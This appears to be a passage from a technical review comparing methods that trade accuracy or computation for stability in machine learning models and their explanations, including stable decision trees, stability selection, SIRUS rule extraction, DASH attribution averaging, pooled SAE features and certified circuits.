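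In the two-rule experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten transformers from scratch that differed only in their seed, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall, while disabling the MLP blocks after the first layer impaired recall but not copying. Circuit sizes were also broadly similar between models, at 73–91 edges for copying and 29–47 for recall, but the researchers did not compare individual edges between seeds. The split between attention and MLP blocks is partly expected, because only attention can move information from one word position to another, so any transformer that learns to copy has to use it.

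## Methods that impose stability and what they cost

Most of the experiments so far measured how stable standard methods are. Some researchers instead build stability into the procedure by choosing among many fitted models, averaging them, or keeping only the parts that recur. Their results show what people have to give up to get that stability.

### Choosing the most typical tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis select stable trees using a measure of how much two trees differ. They write each tree as a list of paths and describe each path by the range of values it allows for every feature and the class it predicts, so the order of the tests within a path doesn't matter. For one feature, the distance between two paths is the difference between their lower limits plus the difference between their upper limits, divided by twice the feature's full range. If one path requires an age of 40–60 and another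 50–60, on a scale from 0 to 100, age adds 10/200 = 0.05 to the distance. A different predicted class adds a penalty. An algorithm then pairs up the two trees' paths to minimize the total distance, which includes a further penalty for any path left unpaired.

Their procedure imitates a hospital that retrains its model when more records arrive:

1. Grow many trees on resamples of the first part of the data, with various depths and leaf sizes.
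2. Grow many more on resamples of the full data.
3. For each tree in the second group, calculate its average distance from the first group and its AUC on held-out cases. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.
4. Discard every tree that another one matches or beats on both measures, with at least one clear win, and choose from the rest.

About five trees usually survive the last step. The table compares the two extremes, averaged over six medical problems.

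| | Most accurate tree | Most stable tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Distance from earlier trees (% of maximum) | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| Different features in the top three over ten data splits | 7.7 | 7.3 |

Choosing the stable tree reduced the distance by 38% and lowered AUC by about 0.04. The stable tree was also the smaller one in four of the six problems, so compactness and stability mostly coincided here.

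The gain is probably smaller than 38%, though. Bertsimas and Digalakis measured the distance to the same earlier trees they had used to choose the stable one, which makes the gain look larger. The distance is also summed over paths, so larger trees can differ more, and per node it fell by only about 20%. The number of different features that reached the top three hardly changed, so the method offers little to a reader who mainly wants to know which features matter.

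The loss in AUC may be overstated too, because the comparison tree had the highest AUC of all the candidates. An analyst using ordinary cross-validation would usually get a tree with a lower AUC. In three of the six problems, the stable tree had a higher average AUC than the cross-validated tree.

### Sequences of models that change slowly

Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, extend the idea to other kinds of model and to any number of updates. At each update b, they train a set of candidates on all the data so far. They then pick one candidate fᵦ per update to minimise the total distance between successive models,

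d(f₁, f₂) + d(f₂, f₃) + …,

on condition that no model's error exceeds the lowest error at that update by more than a share α.

Suppose models A and B have errors of 20.0% and 20.1% at the first update, and C and D have errors of 19.0% and 19.1% at the second. Picking the most accurate model each time gives A and then C. If A and C are five units apart but B and D are only one unit apart, a tolerance of 1% allows choosing B and then D instead. With many updates, choosing the sequence of models becomes a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

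Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of 168,815 patients, school yearbook photos and news headlines. Their abstract reports a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss of predictive power, but the detailed results show that with a tolerance of 5%, the average gain was 30% and the average loss only 0.6%.

| Model | Reduction in distance between successive models | Loss of accuracy on test data |
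|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 0.6% |
| CART | 29% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 14% | 0.1% |
| Neural network | 43% | 0.3% |

The tolerance does not cap the loss on new data. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the actual loss was always well below it, but their results contain four exceptions among 48 settings. In the worst of these, a neural network on the hospital data lost 15% with a tolerance of 10%.

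These gains also come from a sequence chosen in hindsight, after all the data had arrived. In practice, a hospital would deploy the last model of a sequence, then compute a new sequence when new records arrived and deploy the last model of that one. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated this for XGBoost with a tolerance of 1%. Over ten updates, the average distance between deployed models was 12% lower than when they took the most accurate model each time, but at the first update the distance was higher. When they stabilised XGBoost's own importance scores, the average change in its SHAP values fell only from 0.086 to 0.081. XGBoost had the least room for improvement, so other models might do better in this test.

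### Voting on features

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, apply voting to methods such as Lasso. They run the method on about 100 random halves of the data, count how often it selects each feature, and keep the features whose share of the runs reaches a cutoff π, typically between 60% and 90%. Their theorem limits V, the number of irrelevant features that get through:

expected V ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

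where q is the average number of features selected per run and p the number available. With 1,000 features, a cutoff of 90% and 28 features per run, the limit is 784/800, or just under one false selection.

The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable and that the method does no worse than guessing. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), Shah and Samworth later proved bounds that need neither assumption. Their version runs the method on both halves of each random division, as *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) explains.

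Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated the method on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements. They made all but six genes irrelevant by shuffling their values. Lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often Lasso selected them, four of the six unshuffled genes came ahead of every shuffled one. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random between runs, all six did. They proved that this randomised version can find the right features in large samples even when the irrepresentable condition fails, if the effects are strong enough and small groups of features are not too close to redundant.

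The method takes about three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation when there are more features than cases, and about 5.5 times as much when running time grows in proportion to the number of cases. It can also miss features with weak effects.

Near-duplicate variables can be omitted for a different reason. If Lasso picks x₁ in half of the runs and x₂ in the other half, neither reaches a 60% cutoff, so the final list omits both, even if the outcome depends on what they share. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that an analyst could instead count how often at least one member of a related group appears. The answer would then be "x₁ or x₂", which is stable and correct but less specific.

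### Rules that recur across a forest

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) uses votes to build a complete model. It grows a random forest that can split each feature only at ten evenly spaced quantiles, and turns every node of every tree into a rule. It keeps the rules that appear in more than a set share of the trees, drops any that are combinations of more frequent ones, and averages the predictions of the rest. Without the restriction on splits, two trees would almost never split a continuous feature at the same value, so hardly any rule would recur.

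The table averages their results over 19 public datasets (18 for BRL). RIPPER is a greedy rule learner, and BRL uses Bayesian methods to build a short rule list. RuleFit and Node harvest also extract rules from many trees, but select them by optimisation instead of voting. Stability is the number of rules two models share, divided by the average length of their lists.

| Method | Rules | Stability | AUC |
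|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 5 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| BRL | 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.91 |

Compactness was a poor predictor of stability. RIPPER had the shortest lists but was among the least stable methods, while BRL's lists were only one rule longer on average and nearly twice as stable. SIRUS was more stable and more accurate than CART, but its lists were almost twice as long. Its AUC was about 0.04 lower than the full forest's.

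This was a fairly mild test, because any two training sets shared 89% of their cases. A stability of 0.73 on this scale also corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.58. Bénard and colleagues divided continuous features at the same quantiles for every method when measuring stability, so coarser thresholds alone do not explain SIRUS's higher stability.

One example used to test SIRUS resembles the case of the factory whose engineers lost faith in decision trees. The data contain 590 sensor readings for each of 1,567 semiconductor products, of which 104 failed inspection. A pruned CART tree predicted failures about as well as guessing. SIRUS produced six rules with an AUC of 0.70, close to the random forest's 0.71. Two SIRUS models typically shared four or five of their six rules.

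In large enough samples, SIRUS will return the same list of rules almost every time. The proof excludes the case in which a rule's true frequency exactly equals the cutoff, since such a rule could be included or left out however much data there was. With limited data, the same can happen to rules close to the cutoff. SIRUS also needs more computation. It typically grows about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest, because rule frequencies take more trees to stabilize than predictions do.

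Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, adapt the method to numerical outcomes and weight the rules by ridge regression. They attribute RuleFit's instability mainly to its use of Lasso to choose among strongly correlated rules. Their list is stable partly because ridge keeps similar rules. For example, a model of ozone levels in Los Angeles has one rule for an inversion base below 2,110 feet and another for one below 2,960 feet.

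### Averaging attributions

Caraker and colleagues, who proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over all of them, and ranks the averages. They report that 25 or more models bring the rate of reversals below 1%, and give a formula for the number needed:

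M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ², rounded up,

where Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ its standard deviation across models. Averaging over M models shrinks the standard deviation of the gap to σ/√M. The constant is 1.645², which leaves a 5% chance of ranking the weaker feature first if the gaps are normally distributed.

A pair of features with a gap of half a standard deviation needs 11 models, and a pair with a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation needs 271. With 25 models, the chance of a reversal is below 1% only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the two features are interchangeable, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many models there are.

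DASH therefore reports a pair of features as tied when the average gap between them, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. Interchangeable features will correctly come out as tied about 95% of the time. But for a pair with a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, this ratio will be around 2 with 25 models, so DASH may report a tie in one run and an order in the next.

Averaging over seeds also does not reduce variation between samples, because all the models are trained on the same data. The average describes 25 models, but a lender may use only one, and that one may rely on salary even if salary and bonus are tied on average. The lender could instead deploy the average of all 25, but each prediction would take 25 times as much computation.

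In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) use a version that takes more computation. For each person in a dataset, they train a random forest on everyone else up to 400 times, with different seeds. Whenever a forest classifies the left-out person correctly, they record its most important features as votes, which they use to rank the features. On a breast cancer dataset of 683 people, two ordinary forests with different seeds agreed on the top feature but not on the next four. With the voting method, the ranking for the whole group settled within 256 forests per person. Training all 400 for every person would require 273,200 forests.

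As with DASH, the repeated trials remove variation between seeds but not between samples of patients. In the journal version, each person's ranking is also not very specific to that person. Vos and colleagues (2025) use the forest's built-in importance scores, which describe the whole forest, and leaving out one person in 683 barely changes the forest. The method also needs the correct answer for each person, so it can't explain a prediction for a new patient whose outcome is unknown.

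### Pooling SAE features and certifying circuits

Voting also works on the parts of a neural network. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds and removed near-duplicates. They kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear in other runs, which is the usual dictionary size, and briefly tuned the resulting dictionary. An earlier method joined the dictionaries instead, which makes the explanation longer with every run.

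The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard SAE tests. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did much worse. These results are less surprising because the recurring features already carried most of the useful signal. Pooling a modest number of SAEs was enough, which limits the extra computation.

Stability and accuracy may still conflict slightly. During further training, some pooled features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The stability figures measure how often the pooled features occur in ordinary SAEs, which is not quite the same as how closely two pooled dictionaries would agree.

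Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to stop circuits from changing when the examples used to find them change. They make many copies of the example set, delete each example from each copy with probability p, and run an existing circuit search on every copy. A component goes into the final circuit if more than a share τ of the searches include it, and stays out if more than that share exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains on that component.

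They prove a guarantee against any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers r = 5 changes, and each search sees only about a tenth of the examples. Protection against 59 changes would require p = 0.99, so each search would see about one example in a hundred. A completely new sample of prompts would usually involve far more changes than the guarantee covers.

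Within this limit, the formula from Anani and colleagues ensures only that a component keeps a majority of the votes, although they state that the circuit stays unchanged. A component can't switch from "in" to "out", but it can switch from "in" to "undecided". Suppose a search always includes a component unless one particular new example is present. The component has 100% of the votes before that example is added. Afterwards, the example remains in 10% of the copies, so the component's share falls to 90%. With τ = 0.95, the method would then abstain, leaving the component undecided.

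The experimental results are more encouraging. For GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. For image models, they were up to 56% more accurate on shifted data, such as unusual or corrupted images, and used up to 41% fewer neurons. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that some unstable components reflect peculiarities of the examples. In one case, an ordinary circuit for crocodiles included a neuron that responded to birds, and the certified circuit left it out.

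None of this involves retraining the network, which could still change the circuit.

### Comparing the prices

| Method | Accuracy or faithfulness | Size | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tree | AUC 0.04 below the best candidate | 22% fewer nodes | many trees for each update |
| Slow sequences | 0.6% lower on average | depends on the candidates | many models for each update |
| Stability selection | may miss weak or duplicated features | often fewer features | 3–5.5 times cross-validation |
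| SIRUS | AUC 0.06 above CART, 0.04 below a forest | 16 rules, against 9 for CART | about 10 times an ordinary forest |
| DASH | may not match the deployed model | same features, some tied | 25 or more models |
| Pooled SAE | close to an ordinary SAE | unchanged | several SAEs |
| Certified circuits | equal or higher in the reported best cases | up to 80% fewer edges | many circuit searches |

All the methods require extra computation, which is the only drawback they share. The loss of accuracy was usually small, probably because many models predict almost equally well (the Rashomon set), so an analyst can choose a stable one among them.

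The effect on explanation size depends largely on how a method handles interchangeable parts. Stability selection and certified circuits drop parts that get too few votes, so they tend to give shorter explanations, but they can drop both of two interchangeable parts. SIRUS and DASH can keep both, which makes the explanation longer or less decisive. If an analyst must name exactly one of two equally good features, voting or averaging won't make the choice stable. A fixed rule, such as always naming the cheaper measurement, would give the same answer each time, but the choice would come from the rule, not the data.
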